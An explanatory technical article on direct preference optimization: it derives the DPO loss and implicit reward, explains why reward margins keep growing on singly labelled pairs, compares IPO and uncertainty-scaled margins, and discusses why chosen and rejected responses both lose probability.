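# Implicit reward inflation in direct preference optimization: causes and consequences

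## Preference training and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another model has judged one response in each pair to be better, and training raises its probability relative to the other's. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both steps with a single loss function on pairs. Its subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to the implicit reward, a score for any response that can be calculated from the trained model's probabilities.

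Methods related to DPO, such as IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), also learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Together with DPO, they are called direct alignment methods. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert dates SLiC before DPO but credits DPO with setting off the academic movement.

### The probability of a whole response

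A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, and $\pi$ the model. Every term is zero or negative. A response of 100 tokens with a typical token probability of 37% has a log probability of about −100, or a probability of roughly 4 in 10⁴⁴. Any particular long answer, even a good one, is therefore extremely improbable, so the useful quantity is the ratio between two such probabilities. A difference of 1 in log probability corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7, and a difference of 10 to a ratio of about 22,000.

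Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later training, illustrates the problem with a base model that meets a quiz question with "What is the capital of Italy?", since quiz questions on the web usually come in rows. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. The loss, in the form that *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) gives for a research agent, is

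$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where the mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens of the assistant's response and 0 for the instruction and for anything a tool returned. Lowering this loss raises the log probability of the demonstrated response. SFT has no examples of bad answers, so other responses lose probability only because the total must stay at one. A frozen copy of the model after SFT usually serves as the reference model, the fixed point from which preference training starts.

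### Preference pairs and where developers use them

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model rather than a person rating the outputs of other models.

DPO remains a regular stage in the training of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For 200,000 prompts, the institute took the chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model, so the pairs could be labelled without a judge. More SFT on the stronger model's responses had made Olmo worse, but the same responses helped when DPO paired each with a worse one. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the DPO stage raised the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics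 competition from 57.6 to 62.7, though the score on MATH, an easier test, fell from 94.4 to 92.4.

In *Apertus 1.5*, a report on a Swiss family of open models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a larger effort with 245,898 pairs. They generated responses with 24 models, had a judge model score each one, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They also used online DPO, in which the model in training writes the responses and a judge scores them batch by batch. The preference stage raised the average score on their development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) likewise puts online DPO after reinforcement learning, whereas *Limite 1B* (2026) puts a short DPO run before it. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred family trained with more than 200,000 pairs, lists Qwen 3, Llama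 4 and Phi-4 among other models that used DPO. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a narrower experiment, in which training on 2,000 reasoning tasks reduced the model's attempts to call tools it didn't have.

A DPO run that converges does not necessarily improve the model. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), AMD applied preference data from the Olmo project to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. The first DPO run converged, but the model scored lower on downstream tests than it had before. The cause appears to have been a mechanism that spreads work evenly across the sub-networks. The top sub-network changed for 54% of tokens with this mechanism on and 5% with it off.

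### Deriving the loss

Let $r(x,y)$ be a number that measures how good response $y$ is for prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns a difference between two rewards into the probability that a judge prefers the first response:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. The model also requires preferences to be broadly consistent. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences often are not, because choices can be circular when different qualities decide different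 comparisons, and because annotators disagree.

RLHF and DPO share an objective, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the new model. The coefficient β controls how strongly the new model is penalized for diverging from the reference model. Without this penalty, the best solution would put all probability on the highest-scoring response, and errors in the reward would be easier to exploit.

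The objective has an exact solution. Writing the KL divergence as an average, merging it with the reward and dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, a sum over every possible response. Adding and subtracting $\log Z(x)$ gives

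$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right] - \log Z(x)$$

Division by $Z(x)$ makes the expression in the denominator a proper probability distribution, so the first term is itself a KL divergence. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are the same, which settles the optimum:

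$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With β = 0.1, raising a response's reward by one unit multiplies its probability relative to any other response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because there are far too many possible responses. DPO gets around this by solving the last equation for the reward:

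$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference of their rewards. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. The last step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ and asks it to make the observed labels as likely as possible. This gives every response an implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability for it:

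$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the difference between their implicit rewards is the reward margin, $m$, and the loss for a pair depends on nothing else:

$$m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$$ Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, reach the same loss by treating each token as a separate decision, which makes the implicit reward of a response a sum of per-token log ratios.

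The derivation is weakest where it replaces $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$. The reward formula holds for the optimal model, but a model partway through training is not yet optimal. Raheja and Pochhi accordingly describe the KL constraint as holding at the optimum but not restraining the steps toward it. The loss has no separate KL term. For each pair, it depends only on the log probabilities of the two responses under the trained and reference models, and not on any other response the model might give.

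### What each factor of the gradient does

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, opposite to the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\;\sigma(-m)\;\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term sets the direction of the update. Its first part pushes the log probability of the chosen response up, and its second part pushes that of the rejected response down. Both act on the same parameters, and when the responses are similar their effects partly conflict, which is how both probabilities can end up lower.

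The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong order. It is 0.5 at the start, when the two models are identical and every margin is zero. It is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2, so training concentrates on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. The factor shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

The coefficient β multiplies the whole DPO update. Lambert also describes it as fixing the KL distance of the solution towards which DPO steps. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured how far a model with 4 billion parameters moved from its reference at a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence per token was 0.54 for β = 0.01 and peaked at 0.83 for β = 0.002. At very small values the model hardly moved because the updates were too weak, although a smaller β is usually expected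 to permit more movement. These runs used plain gradient descent and unusually small β. The adaptive optimisers common in practice hide part of the effect, and a different learning rate can offset some of it. Even so, a developer cannot tell from β alone how far a trained model has moved.

### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.1 and a single pair changes during training as follows.

| Response | Log probability before | Log probability after | Change | Implicit reward |
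|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −100 | −110 | −10 | −1 |
| Rejected | −105 | −135 | −30 | −3 |

The margin is −1 − (−3) = 2, so the loss falls from log 2 ≈ 0.693 to log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.127. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model's probability that the chosen response wins the comparison rises from 50% to 88%, and a training dashboard would show this pair as a success.

Meanwhile, the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less probable. The rejected response has become about ten trillion times less probable, and that larger fall produced the whole improvement. If the chosen response is 100 tokens long, the typical token probability has fallen only from 37% to 33%, but this drop compounds over the length of the response.

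A very different outcome would have given the same loss. Had the chosen response risen from −100 to −90 and the rejected one fallen from −105 to −115, the implicit rewards would be 1 and −1, and the margin would again be 2. The chosen response would then be 22,000 times *more* probable than at the start. Developers can tell these two models apart only by looking at each implicit reward separately. Lambert's code computes each one in a single line.

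### Three meanings of "inflation"

Most simply, reward inflation means that the margin grows. In the example, the margin rises from 0 to 2, and further training on the same pair would increase it more.

People may also use "inflation" to mean a drift in the absolute level of the implicit rewards. Here both levels fell, so "deflation" would be more accurate. The level is hard to interpret on its own because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* shows, two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal model. The preference pairs therefore don't determine where zero should be. The level does still show whether a response became more or less probable than it was under the reference model.

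If the implicit reward of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by a margin of 2, the model predicts that 88 of 100 judges would pick the chosen response. If only 60 would, the margin should be 0.4, so the model's margin is five times too large. Most datasets cannot reveal this mismatch because they record which response won but not by how much. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes one remedy, online DPO with soft labels. When the reward model is only 55% confident, the training target is a correspondingly weak preference, equivalent to a margin of about 0.2.

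The scale also depends on β. With β = 0.01, the changes in the table would give a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598, although the model would have moved just as far. Kruzhilov attributes this to β combining two quantities. In his derivation, it equals the strength of the KL penalty divided by the noisiness of the annotators, and researchers usually set the noise to 1 without measuring it. He also found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence from the reference differed several-fold. Comparing margins across training recipes is also unreliable. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their online stage and β = 25 in an offline stage that divides each log ratio by the length of the response. For responses of 250 tokens, the two settings give the same implicit reward, but for responses of 1,000 tokens, the second gives a quarter of the first.

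Here, reward inflation means growth of the margin beyond what the preference data support. It may occur even as both implicit rewards fall. With one label per pair, the margin the data support must be estimated, and accuracy on held-out pairs gives a rough guide. *MINT* (2026), a study that includes emotional-support conversations, reports a DPO run on 1,956 pairs in which the validation loss fell from 0.69 to 0.34, accuracy levelled off near 0.84 and the average margin reached about 1.8. If every pair had the same margin, an accuracy of 84% would justify a margin of about 1.7. By that crude measure the margin was not inflated, which agrees with the study's description of the run as stable, though these figures don't show whether the chosen responses gained or lost probability. The study also kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which limits how far the margin can exceed what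 the held-out labels support.

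## Why the reward margin keeps growing

### The best margin for one pair

Whether a margin is too large depends on how many people would agree with the label. Suppose judges prefer the chosen response with probability $p$. Over many labels, a share $p$ supports that order and a share $1-p$ contradicts it, so the average DPO loss for the pair is

$$L(m) = -p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

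The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m) - p$. The loss falls while the model's predicted preference $\sigma(m)$ is below the true one and rises once it is above. The minimum lies where the two are equal:

$$m^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-ratio gap is the margin divided by β. It is how far training must shift the difference between the two log probabilities, measured in nats. One nat is a difference of 1 in natural logarithm.

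| Judges preferring the chosen response | Best margin | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 | Change in relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4 nats | 58-fold |
| 80% | 1.39 | 14 nats | 1 million-fold |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 nats | 3.5 billion-fold |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 nats | 9 × 10¹⁹-fold |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Even a fully supported margin can therefore mean a very large change in relative probability. The last row matters most in practice because most preference datasets label each pair only once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) writes the DPO loss in terms of how many labels favour each response, a count that follows a binomial distribution. With a single label, the recorded frequency can only be 0 or 1, so the chosen response has won 100% of its comparisons, whatever the true $p$.

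Collecting a few more labels per pair still leaves many pairs on which the reward margin can keep growing, because the judges often all agree. If each judge independently has an 80% chance of picking the better response, three judges are unanimous 52% of the time and five judges 33% of the time. As with a single label, the loss on a unanimous pair keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.0067 at a margin of 5 to 0.000045 at 10, and no finite margin minimizes it.

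### How fast it grows

The gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks almost as quickly as the loss, from 0.12 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at a margin of 5. To see what this does to the speed, take a single pair and suppose that the difference between the two responses' gradients keeps a constant length. The margin then obeys

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k\,\sigma(-m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m + e^m = 1 + kt$$

where $k$ is the learning rate times β² times the squared length of that gradient difference. With time in units of $1/k$, the margin reaches 1 after 2.7 units, 2 after 8.4, 5 after 152 and 10 after about 22,000. Later in training, each extra point of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. The margin grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, and the loss falls roughly as $1/t$.

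The same growth is well known in logistic regression. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that some linear rule classifies without error. Scaling up the weights of such a rule always lowers the loss on every example, so no finite weights are optimal. They proved that under gradient descent the size of the weights grows as $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, while their direction converges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, similarly describes the optimiser in the late phase as mostly increasing the size of the weights and only slowly rotating their direction.

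A language model is not linear in its parameters, so the theorem applies to DPO only by analogy. Soudry and colleagues also found that Adam, an adaptive method common in language-model training, converged to a different direction from gradient descent. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of recent gradient size, so shrinking gradients slow it less than they slow gradient descent, and the margin may grow faster than logarithmically.

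### What holds the margin back

The simplest way to limit the margin is to stop training early. Stopping after 8.4 of the time units above leaves the pair at a margin of 2. This margin depends on the learning rate, β and the number of steps, not on $p$. Two pairs with one label each and similar gradients end at similar margins, even if judges would split 60 to 40 on one and 99 to 1 on the other.

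Shared parameters have a less predictable effect. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator* points out that the model can represent only some reward functions because all pairs share the same weights. If a group of pairs looks alike to the model and 10% of them carry the opposite label, the best common margin is 2.2, the same as if each pair had ten labels and one disagreed. A model with enough capacity to memorise the exceptions is not bound by this limit. Sharing can also speed up the growth, since pairs that agree push the weights in the same direction.

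A theorem in *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives conditions under which the reward margin can grow without limit. If a model can correctly rank every pair in a finite dataset without contradictions, and can also multiply the raw scores behind its probabilities by any positive number, then it can push every margin past any threshold.

Contradictory labels can make the best-fitting rewards finite. For responses to a single prompt, a 1957 theorem by Ford gives the exact condition. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates it using a graph with an arrow from each winning response to the one it beat. The best-fitting rewards are finite if and only if a path of arrows leads from every response to every other one.

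Suppose A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. C never wins, so the rewards diverge. Adding one label that prefers C over A reduces the best-fitting margin between A and C from infinity to 0.84. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a condition that guarantees finite rewards and is easier to check: the comparisons link all the responses, and each compared pair has at least one vote in both directions. The probability of meeting this condition approaches one as the number of labels per pair grows, but a prompt with only one pair and one label never meets it.

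### Why β loses its force

Developers raise β to keep the model close to the reference. At the optimum, the log-ratio gap between two responses is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ divided by β, where p is the share of judges who prefer the first, so a higher β narrows the gap only if the numerator is finite. Suppose the reference model finds the two responses equally likely, no other responses are possible, and 80% of judges prefer the first. The optimal model then gives the first response a probability of 53% at β = 10, 80% at β = 1 and 99.9999% at β = 0.1. If the recorded preference is 100%, the numerator is infinite and that probability is 100% at every β.

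Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) criticised DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* because log-odds have no upper limit. They showed that RLHF and DPO both maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty, when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Log-odds rise about as much between 99% and 99.3% as between 50% and 60%, and as the probability of winning approaches 100% they grow enough to outweigh a KL penalty of any strength. The problem is worst with little data, because a response that wins 80% of comparisons in the population can easily win all of the few comparisons in the dataset.

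The argument describes where training leads if it continues indefinitely. In a run that stops at a reward margin of 2, β still determines the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, which is 20 nats at β = 0.1 and 2 nats at β = 1.

A separately trained reward model has the same logistic loss, so its optimal rewards are infinite for the same reason. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this does less harm because developers regularise the reward model in practice, which leaves it underfitted and keeps the rewards finite. Reinforcement learning then treats those rewards as fixed. If two responses differ by 3 reward points and β is 0.1, the optimal gap between their log ratios is 30 nats, and further reinforcement learning does not change that target. In DPO, the reward comes from the log ratio of the model being trained, so every extra step of fitting the reward also changes the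 model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also describes the learned reward function as an important source of regularisation that DPO removes.

This protection is only partial. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying a reward by some number at fixed β has the same effect as dividing β by that number. An overfitted reward model whose reward differences are twice as large as they should be therefore halves the effective KL penalty. A DPO run that stops at a margin of 3 has the same 30-nat gap as the RLHF optimum in the example. RLHF's advantage comes from the frozen reward and from a KL penalty computed on the model's own responses.

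### IPO's fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as a remedy. It replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. The reward for a response becomes its average win rate against responses from a fixed comparison model, and the KL penalty remains effective even when preferences are certain.

Let $h$ be the log-ratio gap, so that $m = \beta h$. Each label enters the loss twice, once in each order. The winner-first order has a target of $1/\beta$ for $h$, and the loser-first order has a target of 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

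$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

β is the weight of the KL penalty, as in DPO, though some papers write it as τ or λ. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) puts β inside the square, which makes the target ½. The two forms have the same minimum, but the second makes it clear that IPO's target margin is 0.5 for every pair, whatever the value of β. At β = 0.1, this is a gap of 5 nats, which a DPO run following the growth law above exceeds almost immediately.

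If a pair has conflicting labels, the best IPO margin is $p - \tfrac12$, which is 0.4 for a 90% preference and 0.49 for a 99% preference, compared with 2.2 and 4.6 under DPO. The squared loss also reduces a margin that has exceeded its target, which the logistic loss never does for a pair with a single label.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a bandit problem, a choice among three actions with no prompt or text. The policy had one parameter per action and started from a uniform reference. Their data contained one comparison per pair: a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. They trained for 18,000 steps with Adam, using ten random seeds per setting. DPO moved all probability to a for every value of β they tried. IPO stayed near the uniform reference when β was large and moved towards a as β fell.

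They also describe a second scenario, in which one action, c, has no recorded win. They report that DPO pushed c's probability to zero regardless of β, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on β. But the printed dataset contains only one win each for a and b, which gives neither loss a gradient on c, so the reported result must come from data in which c lost at least once. The first experiment doesn't have this problem and fits Ford's condition, since no path leads back to a. Both experiments are illustrations with three actions, and they leave language models to future work.

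A fixed target also has drawbacks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds a constant to the reference model's log ratio, so it corrects a wrong ranking only if the constant is larger than the reference's lead for the rejected response. If that lead is 10 nats, a perfect IPO fit at β = 0.1 still leaves the rejected response 5 nats ahead. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can still fall together.

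The bound also applies only to a single round of training. Many developers train in several rounds, using the latest model as the new reference each time. When one response is always preferred to the other, each round of IPO at β = 0.1 adds 5 nats to the gap between their log-probabilities, so ten rounds add 50.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, proved that for consistently ordered preferences, the policy collapses onto the top response when the reference is always the latest model. They found the same behaviour for DPO. They also ran simulations with 4,924 sets of consistent preferences among four responses, built from ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. Diversity fell almost to zero as the reference tracked the latest model more closely or the updates became more aggressive. A fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the final policy can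 still come arbitrarily close to it.

### When the implicit reward is bounded

The formula for $m^*$ gives finite optimal rewards if every preference probability in the data lies strictly between 0 and 1. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, even then, almost any preference data will push the model away from the reference, including on prompts where the reference was already right. This happens because DPO and IPO both measure change from the reference, where the log-ratio gap is always zero.

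Suppose the reference gives one response 80% and the other 20%, exactly matching human preferences. The DPO optimum at β = 1 multiplies the 4 to 1 odds by 4, which raises the first response to 94%. Hu and colleagues define the ideal model as one that reflects preferences in proportion. They prove, under mild assumptions about the labels, that any loss in this family that improves the model on prompts where the reference is poor must move it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference was ideal. A developer who wants the better response every time would count the move to 94% as progress.

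Other recent work has to assume that the reward is bounded or build in a bound. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes IPO as a cure for over-optimisation because DPO's unbounded implicit reward can dominate the KL term. The paper correctly contrasts the two rewards, but IPO-trained models can over-optimise too.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives an error bound for a loss with adaptive margins. The bound assumes that rewards stay below some maximum $R$ and that the reference model gives every response a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. It grows at least as fast as $e^{4R/\beta}/p_{\min}^2$. At $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, the exponential alone exceeds 10¹⁷. The bound is therefore of little practical use for long responses with tiny probabilities.

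### Margins scaled by uncertainty

If people would agree more on some pairs than on others, a natural step is to give the pairs different margins. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses the margin from a separate reward model to control the implicit margin. Mohri and Zhong scale the required margin by the difference in meaning between the two responses, because a large fixed margin would force a model to assign very different rewards to responses that mean nearly the same thing. Their version reached a 58.5% head-to-head win rate in generation quality.

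Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use annotators' statements of how strongly they prefer the winner. Their main variant replaces the margin in the DPO loss with

$$\frac{m - \delta}{q}$$

where δ grows with the stated strength and $q$ is a noise scale for the prompt. They prove that a single comparison cannot determine $q$, and most prompts in their training data have only one pair. Their solution pools information across prompts. They train five auxiliary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and score every pair with the model that has not seen its prompt. A small network then predicts $q$ from features of the prompt, within limits of 0.5 and 2.

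With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a version that also divides log ratios by response length won 68.0% of comparisons against DPO on 400 prompts and 65.3% on 800, as judged by a reward model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a stronger model as judge, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. This version differs from DPO in its margins, noise scale and treatment of length, so we can't tell from these results how much the noise scale contributes.

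The modified loss is still logistic and has no finite minimum for a pair with one label. Under the constant-gradient assumption, the margin eventually grows as $q \log t$. A prompt with $q = 2$ therefore starts with weaker updates, but late in training its margin grows twice as fast as that of a prompt with $q = 1$. A softer label gives the loss a finite minimum. If each label is assumed to be 90% reliable, the optimal margin is 2.2. The soft labels in Phoenix-VL 1.5 work on the same principle.

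### Defect or ordinary fitting

Growth of this kind is often harmless for a classifier. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes over its data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the size of the last layer's weights doubled. The loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the error rate on those images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss rose because all the scores were growing, which increased the loss on the few images the classifier still got wrong. In their view, the rising loss "does not actually represent the model getting worse".

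Mohri and Zhong find that margin growth can be useful. They prove that without a minimum separation between scores, a model can come arbitrarily close to the best achievable loss and still rank a pair wrongly. Their guarantee for DPO tightens as the separation increases. On finite data without contradictions, increasing the margins makes a low loss imply a correct ranking.

Both results concern the order of the scores, but a language model's behavior also depends on their size. Doubling every implicit reward keeps each training pair in the same order but doubles every log-ratio gap from the reference model. By the equivalence Lamparth and colleagues describe, this gives the same model as the original rewards with β halved. Reward growth that leaves a classifier's decisions unchanged can therefore change which responses the model writes.

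How much of the growth is a defect depends on the missing preference probabilities, so it can differ between two runs whose training curves look identical. Suppose a pair ends training at a margin of 5. If 99% of judges would agree with the label, a margin of 4.6 is justified, and only 8% of the growth is inflation. If 80% would agree, a margin of only 1.4 is justified, and 72% of the growth is inflation, which adds 36 nats to the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses at β = 0.1.

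If the loss on held-out pairs rises while accuracy stays level, the margins have, on average, grown larger than the agreement in the preference labels justifies. Soudry and colleagues advise developers of classifiers to ignore such a rise and watch the error rate. Developers who did the same with DPO would miss inflated checkpoints, because multiplying every margin by the same positive number leaves the error rate unchanged.

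## Why both responses can become less probable

Developers often find that the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability during DPO training, and that the rejected one loses it faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log probability of the chosen responses.

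### What the loss leaves free

The DPO loss depends only on the reward margin, so lowering both log probabilities by the same amount does not change the loss. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) generalise this with linear algebra in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They put the log ratios between the trained and the reference model, for every possible response to every prompt, in one vector $v$. Each preference pair has a vector $q$ with +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else, so its reward margin is $\beta\, q \cdot v$. These vectors are the rows of a matrix $Q$, which has one column per possible response.

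$Q$ has far more columns than rows, so it has a large null space, meaning that many changes $u$ satisfy $Qu = 0$. Adding such a change to $v$ leaves every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. If $u$ lowers the probabilities of the responses in the data, the probabilities of responses outside the data can rise to keep the total at one without affecting the loss.

Their smallest example has one prompt and three possible responses. In the dataset, $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ once, $y_2$ is preferred to $y_1$ once, and $y_3$ never appears. The loss is therefore lowest when the margin between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is zero. If the reference model gives these two equal probability, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimise the loss, and so do (0, 0, 1). Strictly, the second solution is a limit, since the log of zero is undefined. But (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) has the same loss as (0.5, 0.5, 0), as does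 any other model that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal, nonzero probability.

Both responses can become less probable even when the preference labels do not conflict. If the only label prefers $y_1$, lowering the log-probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ by the same amount still leaves the margin unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues use conflicting labels to meet the conditions of their theorem. The conflict gives the loss a finite minimum, which a single label does not.

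More labels don't help either. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, consider the loss averaged over the whole distribution of pairs, which is equivalent to having unlimited labels. Given any model that minimises this loss, we can multiply the probability of every response that can appear in the data for a given prompt by the same positive factor. The new model also minimises the loss, however it distributes the remaining probability among other responses. If the responses in the data together hold 20% of the probability, the factor can be anything between 0 and 5. The RLHF optimum is one of these minimisers, but the RLHF objective rules out the others because its KL penalty covers every response the model might write.

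In a toy experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three possible actions at each step. The data contained a single preference between two paths. After SFT on the preferred path, DPO, IPO and SLiC all lowered the probability of the paths in the data and raised the probability of some paths outside it.

The null space explains why the loss allows both responses to become less probable, but not why they do. If training could adjust each log ratio directly, it would never move along the null space, because the loss doesn't change in that direction. Something else has to push the model that way.

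### The average implicit reward

One argument makes the fall a matter of arithmetic. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues consider the average implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference model. At the level of whole responses, their identity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

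This is the definition of the KL divergence multiplied by −β, with the two models in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. Both sides are zero before training. Once the trained model differs from the reference, the right side is negative, so the average implicit reward has fallen.

The identity applies to responses drawn from the reference model, which need not resemble the chosen responses. However, developers commonly use SFT to train the reference model on the chosen responses, as the original DPO paper recommends. If that model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses well, the identity applies to them too, and their average implicit reward should fall.

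Rafailov and colleagues checked this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with competing summaries. When they ran SFT first, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses both declined as the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

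The argument does not prove that the chosen response becomes less probable, because the average log ratio can fall while the chosen response gains probability. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and training changes these to 60%, 20% and 20%. The first response, which is the chosen one, is now 1.5 times as probable, yet the average log ratio under the reference model is −0.12. The identity also describes fresh samples from the reference model, so a model could memorise the chosen responses in its training set and make them all more probable without violating it.

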